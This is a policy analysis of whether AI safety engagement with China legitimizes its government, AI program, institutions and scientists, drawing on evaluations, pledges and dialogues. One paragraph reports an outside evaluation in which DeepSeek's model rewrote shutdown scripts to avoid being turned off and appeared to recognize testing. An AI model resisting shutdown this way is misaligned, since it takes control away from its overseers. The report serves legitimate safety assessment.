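The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the relationship, similarly calls Xi Jinping "General Secretary", his title as head of the Communist Party. Western media and officials usually call him "President". NTD reported that the Commission chose "General Secretary" because it is the title "by which he derives his authority", and considered "President" misleading because it suggests that Xi won a democratic election. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also mostly writes "General Secretary" in its 2026 papers.

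The Commission is right about the source of Xi's power. Its assumption that the title "President" leads readers to think he was fairly elected is more doubtful, since plenty of dictators have called themselves president and few foreigners concluded that they had won a fair vote. A survey could test this by referring to "President Xi" for some people and "General Secretary Xi" for others, then asking both groups how he came to office.

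Even if the title "President" has little effect, organizers of AI meetings have reason to be careful with such words. Scientists who thanked "President Xi" for his leadership in a joint statement would be praising a ruler as well as agreeing about AI. They can easily avoid this by leaving national leaders out of the statement.

### Kim Jong Un in Singapore

Isolated rulers have much more to gain from a meeting. On June 12, 2018, Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore and became the first sitting US president to meet a North Korean leader. Brookings' *What Kim Jong-un and Trump each achieved in Singapore* listed "legitimization of his regime internationally" first among Kim's gains and attributed it to both the meeting and Trump's lavish praise. DW emphasized the sight of the two men in front of both countries' flags and quoted Abraham Denmark, a former Pentagon official, who thought Kim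 had "scored a huge propaganda win".

Commentators described different gains for Kim from his summit with Trump. Grzelczyk, in *Kim Jong Un Emerges a Clear Winner as Trump Reverts to Type*, wrote that Kim had "secured the highest form of recognition", though Washington did not establish diplomatic relations with his government. AP's *Kim Jong Un got lots to brag about from summit* stressed a gain in status, since he had stood as an equal with the leader of the world's most powerful nation. An expert quoted by Voice Online said North Korea's primary goal was acceptance as a legitimate nuclear power. That kind of acceptance concerns the country's weapons more than its form of government, so another government could have accepted that North Korea would keep its bomb and still have thought the regime monstrous.

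AFP's *Back-slapping Trump summit legitimises Kim, say critics* (2018) reported that some of the summit's defenders saw positive aspects to Kim gaining acceptance. Others argued that the meeting had made war less likely, according to Carnegie Council's *“In Defense of the Trump-Kim Summit”: A Rebuttal* (2018), which disagreed with them. These defenders saw any legitimacy that Kim gained as either useful or an acceptable downside of the meeting.

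Verdicts like these are experts' predictions of what foreigners would think. Survey experiments on authoritarian reforms come closer to measuring what foreigners do think. But the experts had a plausible reason to expect a large effect. No sitting American president had ever agreed to meet a North Korean leader, so Trump's decision to do so was informative. He also added personal praise, which a more reserved president could have left out.

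American presidents have been meeting Chinese leaders since 1972. In September 2026 Trump received Xi on a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Anyone willing to think better of the Chinese government because of American contact already had a reason to in the state visit, and the AI dialogue added very little to it.

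### What is left to confer on China

The more acceptance a state already has, the less another meeting can add, which social scientists call a ceiling effect. Nearly every government has diplomatic relations with Beijing, and most do a good deal of business with it. One more official dialogue adds little to that acceptance, and a closed meeting of scientists adds even less.

Many people in democracies still think that the Communist Party has no right to govern China. They could in principle change their minds, but AI talks are unlikely to persuade them, because governments justify the talks by the danger of AI and not by the Party's merits. Decades of summits and trade deals have not persuaded them either.

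Talks with China could confer more legitimacy than they do now if the country became isolated again. After soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States suspended high-level contacts with Beijing. During a similar break, a meeting about AI might be the first public contact between senior officials, and observers could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington was ready to move on. The objection that talks legitimize the regime would be much stronger in that case than it is against routine talks.

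## Legitimizing the state's AI program

People can accept a state's AI program, meaning its AI companies and laboratories and the agencies that fund and regulate them, even if they consider its government illegitimate. For example, a bank in Jakarta can run a Chinese AI model even if its directors think the Communist Party has no right to rule China. Accepting the program could mean accepting any of three claims: that its systems are safe, that the state governs AI properly, or that the country is entitled to inputs such as advanced chips and to a part in writing international rules.

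These beliefs rest on different evidence, and people can hold one without the others. A government that joins one of China's AI partnerships may want cheap models and not care how Beijing regulates them. An American official may want China to help write the rules because he thinks its models are unsafe.

### Whether the systems are safe

Contact can show that a Chinese model is safe only if it produces test results for that model from testers the audience trusts. Most contact does not. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety group based in Beijing, briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was at the time weighing new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. OpenAI's staff may have learned something about Chinese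 safety research, but the visit was not evidence that any Chinese model was safe.

Testers don't necessarily need contact either. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Contact can reveal more about whether Chinese researchers know how to test AI models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points to Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to what his company had found. Clark knows a lot about such tests and has no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese laboratory, so his comment is decent evidence of its skill. It isn't evidence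 that Chinese models are safe, since a skilled tester may find that they are dangerous.

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, commissioned a much more informative evaluation from Concordia. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models. But the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

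### What Chinese developers promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that proposed a system for testing models during development. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the commitments "largely mirror global industry promises".

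SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Only nine had results available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies could have tested them privately.

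Another count looks much better for the companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside at least one release over the past year. She credits the figure to Concordia AI, which released its annual *State of AI Safety in China* report on July 14, 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

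Both counts can be right, because Concordia counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts releases. A developer that publishes results for one model and nothing for its next forty is one of Concordia's five but adds only one to SemiAnalysis's 31. SemiAnalysis also went back to 2021, and its 857 releases from nine companies must include many minor versions. Concordia's figure is a better guide to how many companies now publish anything, and SemiAnalysis's to how routine the practice is. Neither is evidence that the 2024 pledge made publication normal.

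SemiAnalysis's percentage covers only Chinese companies, so it has no direct American equivalent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rougher comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using public evidence and survey answers, and the table gives their grades for the American and Chinese companies. "Risk assessment" covers how a company tests its models, and "safety framework" covers its published plan for managing severe risks.

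| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies are well ahead of the Chinese ones, none of which had published a full safety framework. But xAI did worse overall than Z.ai and Alibaba, so being based in the United States doesn't guarantee good practice. The Institute also admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. American companies also have a legal reason to publish, because several states, including California and New York, have passed disclosure laws.

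In one respect DeepSeek gave its outside testers more freedom than OpenAI did. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of outside evaluations appeared in its own safety reports. Concordia, which tested DeepSeek's model, had full control of the text of its own report. But Concordia published in late November, and the model's version number, 0813, suggests that it dates from mid-August, so early users did not have the results.

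### What *anquan* means

Chinese companies also test models for their government, because they must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before legally launching it. These tests cover more than most foreigners would expect "AI safety" to include.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against threats). Ding translates it as "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In official use it also includes political security, and therefore controlling what people can read. So an American and a Chinese official could sign a statement supporting "AI safety" with quite different duties in mind.

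In July 2025 China Media Project warned against taking this shared language as a sign of agreement. Its main evidence was a set of standards from the internet regulator, due to take effect that November. The standards required developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 main risks. Some of these risks matched international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" came first on the list. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

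Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge had contributed to these standards. China Media Project inferred that the signatories probably used "AI safety and security" to mean a Party-led effort that puts political security first. It also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

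Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, had read the same pledge more hopefully. In an article that China Media Project quotes, he found "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. His finding is compatible with the warning, because the same company can test whether its model helps terrorists make a pathogen and whether it calls Taiwan a democracy. Foreigners may welcome the first test and object to the second.

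A broader comparison supports Singer. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coded 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations, so their result doesn't depend on what Chinese officials tell foreign audiences. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and governments that name the same risk can put different amounts of effort into addressing it.

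Since then, Chinese institutions have paid more attention to extreme risks. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, acknowledged that people could lose control of AI but gave the problem medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026 Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. Beijing has also made rules that have little to do with catastrophe or censorship, such as a ban on virtual partner services for minors, which Concordia AI describes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

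Political control has not receded, though. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites July 2026 research that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI. Chinese officials seem to have expanded *anquan* to include catastrophic risks without removing anything from it.

Contact would show that China governs AI properly only if it produced evidence that China's rules against extreme risks work and that foreigners can accept those rules without accepting its censorship. A joint statement about "AI safety" provides neither kind of evidence, but organizers can at least avoid the term's ambiguity by naming the danger. For example, "Models should not copy themselves to other computers to escape shutdown" means much the same in English and Chinese and does not concern the treatment of Uyghurs.

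Mutual recognition of test results would confer far more legitimacy than a statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, has proposed exploring it. He chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, and one of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. If an American agency accepted a Chinese certificate in place of its own tests, it would treat the Chinese system as trustworthy. If the certificate also covered political content, the agency would endorse that part too. The agency could reduce this problem by recognizing only the results of particular tests, such as those that check whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

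### Chips for safety

Safety engagement would have to ease the fears behind US export controls to make China seem entitled to advanced American chips. One of those fears is that Chinese AI will strengthen China's military, and safety talks do little to ease it because a careful laboratory can still work for the army. Engagement can much more easily make China seem entitled to help write AI rules, because inviting China already amounts to admitting that the rules would achieve little without it.

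China already wants a larger part in global AI governance. In July 2025 it proposed a global AI cooperation organization, though Concordia AI's *Special Edition* called the details and timelines vague. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 gives China little power over rules. Its purpose, according to *Urgent* (2026) from China's state news agency, Xinhua, is to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits".

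A better reputation could help China obtain advanced AI chips. In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. American officials who wanted such a deal would have a reason to describe Chinese laboratories as responsible, since that would make the sales look less reckless. If Congress and the public believed them, China could gain more computing power.

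Singer thinks the United States should reject this bargain in 2026 as it did in 2024, when the Chinese delegation came to the Geneva talks hoping to get the controls lifted. He wants narrow talks about extreme risks instead, because managing those risks is in both countries' interest. If he is right about that interest, lifting the controls would reward Beijing for managing risks it already had reason to manage. Thorbecke also opposes trading chip access or tariff truces for safety promises, and wants the talks kept separate from the rest of the economic contest.

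The bargain is doubtful for other reasons too. China would keep the chips if it later broke its promise, and outsiders would struggle to check many of the measures it might promise. A promise made in exchange for chips would also be less informative, just as a visit is less informative when a president trades favors for it. A government that expects a reward for safety measures also has a reason to delay them until it gets one.

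A trade would make more sense if Washington wanted a concession that Beijing might refuse to make without getting something in return, such as slowing Chinese AI development. As Lee notes, neither side agreed in September to slow anything down, and Trump said he still intended to outpace China.

Keeping AI safety apart from trade may be hard. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI during economic and trade consultations a few days before Xi's visit. Officials who discuss tariffs and AI at the same consultations can easily connect the two, even if nobody formally proposes a bargain. Beijing, conversely, worries that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, a warning Thorbecke cites from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

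Safety research can help a state develop its AI. RAND points out that a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train it to do so. Research on how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It suggests that talks favor subjects such as incident reporting, which China's AI regulations already require and which the United States could learn about from China.

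### When engagement lowers a program's standing

Engagement can also make a program look worse, if the rival accepts a standard and then visibly misses it. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu joined other companies in pledging to develop frameworks for managing severe risks. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that the company, by then called Z.ai, had not published one. Because Zhipu signed, critics can say that it has not visibly kept its word, which is a more serious criticism than lacking a document that some American companies publish.

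This works only if the promise is specific enough to break. China can keep a promise to "exchange views" almost entirely by attending meetings. A commitment to publish test results before every major release would be easy to check, and judging by SemiAnalysis's count, most Chinese developers would probably not meet it at present.

Outsiders also need to know which companies failed. CAICT found high risks when it tested Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymized most of the results, which spared individual companies embarrassment. For 2026, CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicize results. If it named only the companies that did well, the tests would improve the program's reputation regardless of the average result.

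The standard is less persuasive when the engaging side also fails to meet it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to dangerous limits. A Chinese company that broke a similar promise could fairly reply that its American critics had done the same.

Closed talks can expose a state's weaknesses to only a few people. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American negotiators might think less of China's safety work after such talks, while the public, who saw only that the two sides had met, might think slightly better of it.

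Publishing a bad result can also improve a company's reputation. Concordia's evaluation gives readers good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's model, particularly without guardrails. But they could reasonably trust the company more, because a company that wanted only good publicity would have been unlikely to give up its veto over the findings.

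## Legitimizing particular state-linked institutions

Foreigners who want to discuss AI safety with China have to choose which institution to approach, such as the internet regulator, the industry ministry, a university or a laboratory. An institution can gain three things when foreigners treat it as their counterpart.

A state-linked institute that foreign officials consult on AI safety can claim to speak for its country. If officials from several governments bring it their questions, others will probably do the same. Its staff can then tell their own government what foreign officials think, which makes them useful at home too.

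A state-linked institution that foreign counterparts engage with can gain an advantage over domestic rivals for the same role. For example, a laboratory whose director has just met foreign testers has a better case for next year's budget than one that nobody abroad has contacted.

A state-linked institution can also gain cover for its other work from AI safety engagement. Suppose an institute runs AI safety workshops and builds surveillance software for the police. Foreigners who know it only from the workshops may think it is a group of scientists worried about AI, and its managers can mention their foreign partners when asked about the software.

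A state-linked institute can use foreign meetings to claim that it speaks for China or deserves a rival's budget, and these claims get stronger as more people hear about the meetings. It can also use the meetings as cover for its other work, but that works only until the audience looks up what else the institute does.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings' partner in the long-running dialogue, has quite openly used its foreign contacts as a credential. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI in China and the United States, begins by mentioning the 14 dialogues the two organizations have held since October 2019. The report came out a month after Washington and Beijing agreed to start official AI talks, and its contributors drew on the dialogues to suggest what the two countries could do.

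### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes. China had no such institute. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* reports that foreign AI policy experts told the Chinese they would need one even to be considered for an invitation.

Several groups wanted to be China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy also competed to own the new body. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, is a network of existing organizations,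 so the government didn't have to choose among them.

It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Lab, which both develop and test models
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which do research
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which both sit under the industry ministry

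Tsinghua is at the center of the network, and CnAISDA lists a Tsinghua address and phone number. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for the association. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did.

Its main function was to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues thought the different order might be a way to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

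The association's link to the government is less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads the Tsinghua center, wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but couldn't identify the supporting agency, though they suggested it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. A year later, Sheehan wrote that he and others had been told the association was under the NDRC, though not formally part of the government. This is some confirmation, but Sheehan doesn't name his sources, who may overlap with those of Singer and colleagues.

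CnAISDA had changed little by mid-2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it still did not test or evaluate models. That July, CnAISDA held a closed-door event in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, says the association, "representing China", will strengthen its exchanges with safety institutes around the world. Speakers from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab gave the technical talks, which covered work such as safety benchmarks.

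### What contact adds to a body built for contact

Most of CnAISDA's work consists of meetings with foreigners. It has no laboratories or staff, so it would have very little to do without these meetings, while the internet regulator would still register AI models. Foreign contact therefore adds more to CnAISDA's standing than it would to an established agency's.

That standing may not matter much inside China, though. Singer and colleagues expected the real effect to come through CnAISDA's members and the scientists who lead them, who had gained political capital from the launch. Sheehan was unsure whether the association had any power beyond theirs. Tsinghua probably benefits most when a foreign delegation accepts CnAISDA's invitation.

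If Sheehan's account of the 2024 discussions is right, foreigners influenced the association before it existed, because the prospect of an invitation helped its Chinese supporters make their case. But the condition was only that China form an institute, which Beijing could do without creating a new testing agency. A government that wants a rival to build real testing capacity would have to ask for that specifically.

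### The network that China wanted to join

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes China as "left out" at the outset and CnAISDA as a way for it to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

The network has since changed its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was still not among them when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, as the list in AISI's *International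 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

CnAISDA's loose structure can't fully explain China's absence. France also divided the work among several existing organizations. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that the EU's member body, the AI Office, is a regulator that does almost no research. Having an institute doesn't guarantee membership either, since India announced one in January 2025 and is not a member.

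A seat would mean something different now because the network's first guidance document covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and measure a model's full capabilities. A Chinese member that tests models, such as Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT, would have more to offer on these subjects than CnAISDA.

Beijing has also founded its own international AI organization. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai in July 2026, with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia among its founding members and the UN Secretary-General at the signing ceremony. Chinese officials can lead there without needing an invitation, but the organization doesn't give Chinese testers regular contact with American and British ones, which is the part of the older network that would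 be hardest to replace.

### How governments have chosen their counterparts

Governments can disagree about the same institution. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The United States has put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. An endorsement from Singapore may still help the academy in Southeast Asia, but it evidently didn't determine American policy toward the academy.

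The foreign ministry led China's side of the official talks in Geneva in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the ministry's department for North America and Oceania took the lead, while the agencies that normally negotiate on technical AI governance attended in support.

The 2026 talks have gone through economic officials instead. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at September's trade consultations the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the main American spokesman, even on subjects far from trade. In November he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

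CnAISDA can claim to represent China to other safety institutes, but evidently not in the main official talks with Washington, where it has no visible role. Asia Society says American officials, including those at CAISI, have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

The choice of counterpart will matter more if the talks become technical. Bessent expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan thinks the best counterpart for mandatory testing would be the Cyberspace Administration of China, because it writes and enforces the binding rules. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Working with the agency would give American testers access to officials with real power, but it would also treat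 China's chief online censor as an authority on safety.

American negotiators could ask to talk to Shanghai AI Lab, which has expertise but can't order companies to do anything. Sheehan sees this tension throughout the Chinese system, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and those who have it often have little experience or interest in talking to foreigners.

Asia Society thinks official talks could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, stronger group of CnAISDA's members, and would welcome that. But Beijing chooses its own delegation, so Washington can't simply decide which members benefit. Foreigners have more freedom in unofficial contact, where a university can approach any laboratory it likes.

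### Whether an institution can be legitimized apart from its state

Some critics would call it pointless to choose among institutions, because the Party controls every candidate. There is good evidence of that control. Sheehan writes that the Party holds the real political power in state organizations and exercises it through direct reporting lines or internal Party committees. University presidents are generally Party officials. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* found that Chinese industry alliances have helped to place Party officials and committees in the governance of their private members, so even private companies are not entirely separate from the Party. These critics would argue that if the Party can overrule an institute's director whenever it likes, anyone who accepts the institute is accepting the Party.

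The opposing view is that Chinese institutions compete for money, mandates and the attention of senior leaders, so foreigners who choose to engage with one shift influence toward it. Asia Society describes China's AI governance as "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another's authority. In 2024, for example, institutions rushed to become China's safety institute.

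China's state-linked institutions can compete with one another even though they all answer to the Party. Foreign engagement can therefore strengthen one institution relative to another, while the Party may benefit either way. That competition is little comfort if the only concern is that the Party might benefit, but anyone who wants cautious scientists to have more influence over Chinese policy than the censors do has a reason to care which institution gets the foreign visitors.

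Foreigners can recognize Shanghai AI Lab's competence without treating it as independent of the state. They can judge whether it designs good tests without forming a view of the Party, because they can read its methods and try to reproduce its results. But the laboratory might be unable to publish a result that embarrassed the leadership, and a foreign partner should assume that the government can learn anything the laboratory knows.

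There is decent evidence that Chinese institutions compete, but much less that foreign attention has shifted budgets or legal powers between them. Singer and colleagues argue, from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents, that foreign forums strengthened China's safety experts. This is serious work, but it can't isolate the effect of foreign contact. And when several institutions wanted to be China's safety institute, Beijing put the main contenders into one association. It can use this power to offset much of the advantage that foreigners give any single institution.

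The more firmly CnAISDA's leaders claim to speak for China, the harder it is for them to present themselves to foreigners as separate from its government. The association's ambiguous status lets them avoid choosing between the two, since they can cite official support when they need authority and their university posts when they need distance from the government.

### Questions to ask about a particular institution

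Three questions would settle most of this for a given institution.

If the Chinese Communist Party or a government ministry appoints an institution's leaders, foreigners shouldn't present the institution as independent. Those appointments also make it a more credible channel to the government, so an organizer who wants to pass a message to Beijing might prefer it.

An institution that engages on AI safety may also do military work. CCID, for example, has an arm that works with the military industry, including what it describes as testing services. Singer and colleagues learned this without secret sources, so a foreign partner could have too. In January 2026 the Tsinghua center held a forum on AI and international security with experts from several institutions, including China's National Defense University, and one of the topics was the militarization of AI (Fudan CGAIG's *CGAIG Participates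 in CISS Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026)). This is unsurprising for a center whose dialogue with Brookings is about national security, and its links to military scholars may even make it more useful.

The Ministry of State Security is a harder case. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The ministry is also China's foreign intelligence service, and Sheehan notes that it helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. A weakness its staff found during a joint safety test could be just as useful for spying.

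If five Chinese laboratories could run the same test, American engagement with one gives it an advantage over the other four. Contact changes little among domestic rivals when only one agency has the legal power to act, because Beijing has already chosen that agency. In early 2025 RAND argued that the lack of an official Chinese safety institute need not hold Americans back, since several institutions already did similar work. Because there are several, Americans who engage with one favor it over the others, whether or not they intend to.

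| | CnAISDA | Cyberspace Administration | Tsinghua's security center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Unclear; the association is reportedly under the NDRC | The Party leadership | Probably the university, under Party oversight |
| What else does it do? | Very little itself, but its members do a lot | Regulates and censors online content | Research and forums on international security |
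| Who else could play the role? | Several of its own members | Nobody with the same powers over AI models | Other universities and think tanks |

Contact would give the Cyberspace Administration little advantage over its domestic rivals, but it might make the agency look more like a safety agency and less like a censor to foreigners who didn't know its other work. Organizers can reduce that risk by describing all of the agency's work in their invitations and reports. Favoritism is the bigger problem with laboratories, and a foreign testing agency could limit it by running the same test with two laboratories and publishing both sets of results.

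## Legitimizing individual scientists

Foreigners lose most of their interest in a minister when he leaves office, but a computer scientist's standing depends on what other computer scientists think of her work, and her government can't decide that for them. Officials who can't judge the work themselves often rely on those opinions when choosing whom to ask for advice, so foreign colleagues can help a scientist get a hearing from her own government.

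### From foreign recognition to influence at home

Suppose a little-known researcher in Shanghai signs a statement on AI risk next to Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. An official in Beijing reads about it and infers that she is good at her job, or at least that she can tell him what worries Western scientists. He asks her to brief his department and later to join an advisory committee. If the committee then changes a rule because of her, her recognition abroad has given her influence over policy at home.

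But the official may want only her impressions of the Americans, or the committee may never decide anything. She could also influence policy without gaining standing, if she came home with a good idea and the official would have listened to her anyway.

Foreign ties can also make people suspicious of a scientist. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear arms control. Guest and colleagues note that some people associated with Pugwash lost influence because others thought they were dealing with the enemy. The conferences also took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered biased toward communism. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of talking to communist stooges.

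An official's reaction probably depends on how much he already trusted the scientist. He may consider a trusted adviser's foreign friends useful but see a security risk in those of a scientist he doesn't know. Foreign recognition therefore offers the researcher in Shanghai more than it offers a famous professor, but it is also more dangerous for her.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

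The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five public statements signed by Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) and Andrew Yao (Tsinghua University), both Turing Award winners, founded the series with Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the founders wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

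The series' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, has the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the fifth.

| Meeting | Date | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | "Red lines", including a ban on developing AI that can copy itself autonomously or deceive its creators |
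| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, and proof of safety before developers deploy powerful models |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations and verifiable red lines, because some AI systems already undermine human control |
| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London statement is the most specific about timing. Its signatories predicted that, within a year, individuals and groups with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that previously only states had. They wanted governments and developers to agree on danger thresholds that would trigger testing before release, and to put those thresholds in a legal compact, because they thought voluntary promises were not enough.

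Yao has signed all five statements. Other Chinese signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research and two staff members of CAICT, the state think tank. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but it names none of them and mentions no commitment.

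### Whether the dialogues raised anyone's standing in China

In June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, Xi Jinping sent Yao what Trivium China's *Thank you for your service* (2024) calls a rare personal letter. Ling, in *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao*, reports that Xi was replying to a letter from Yao and praised his service in the 20 years since he returned to China from the United States. Yao had won the Turing Award in 2000, moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and given up his American citizenship. The anniversary and Yao's career explain the timing and the honor well enough without assuming that Xi was rewarding him for leading the dialogues.

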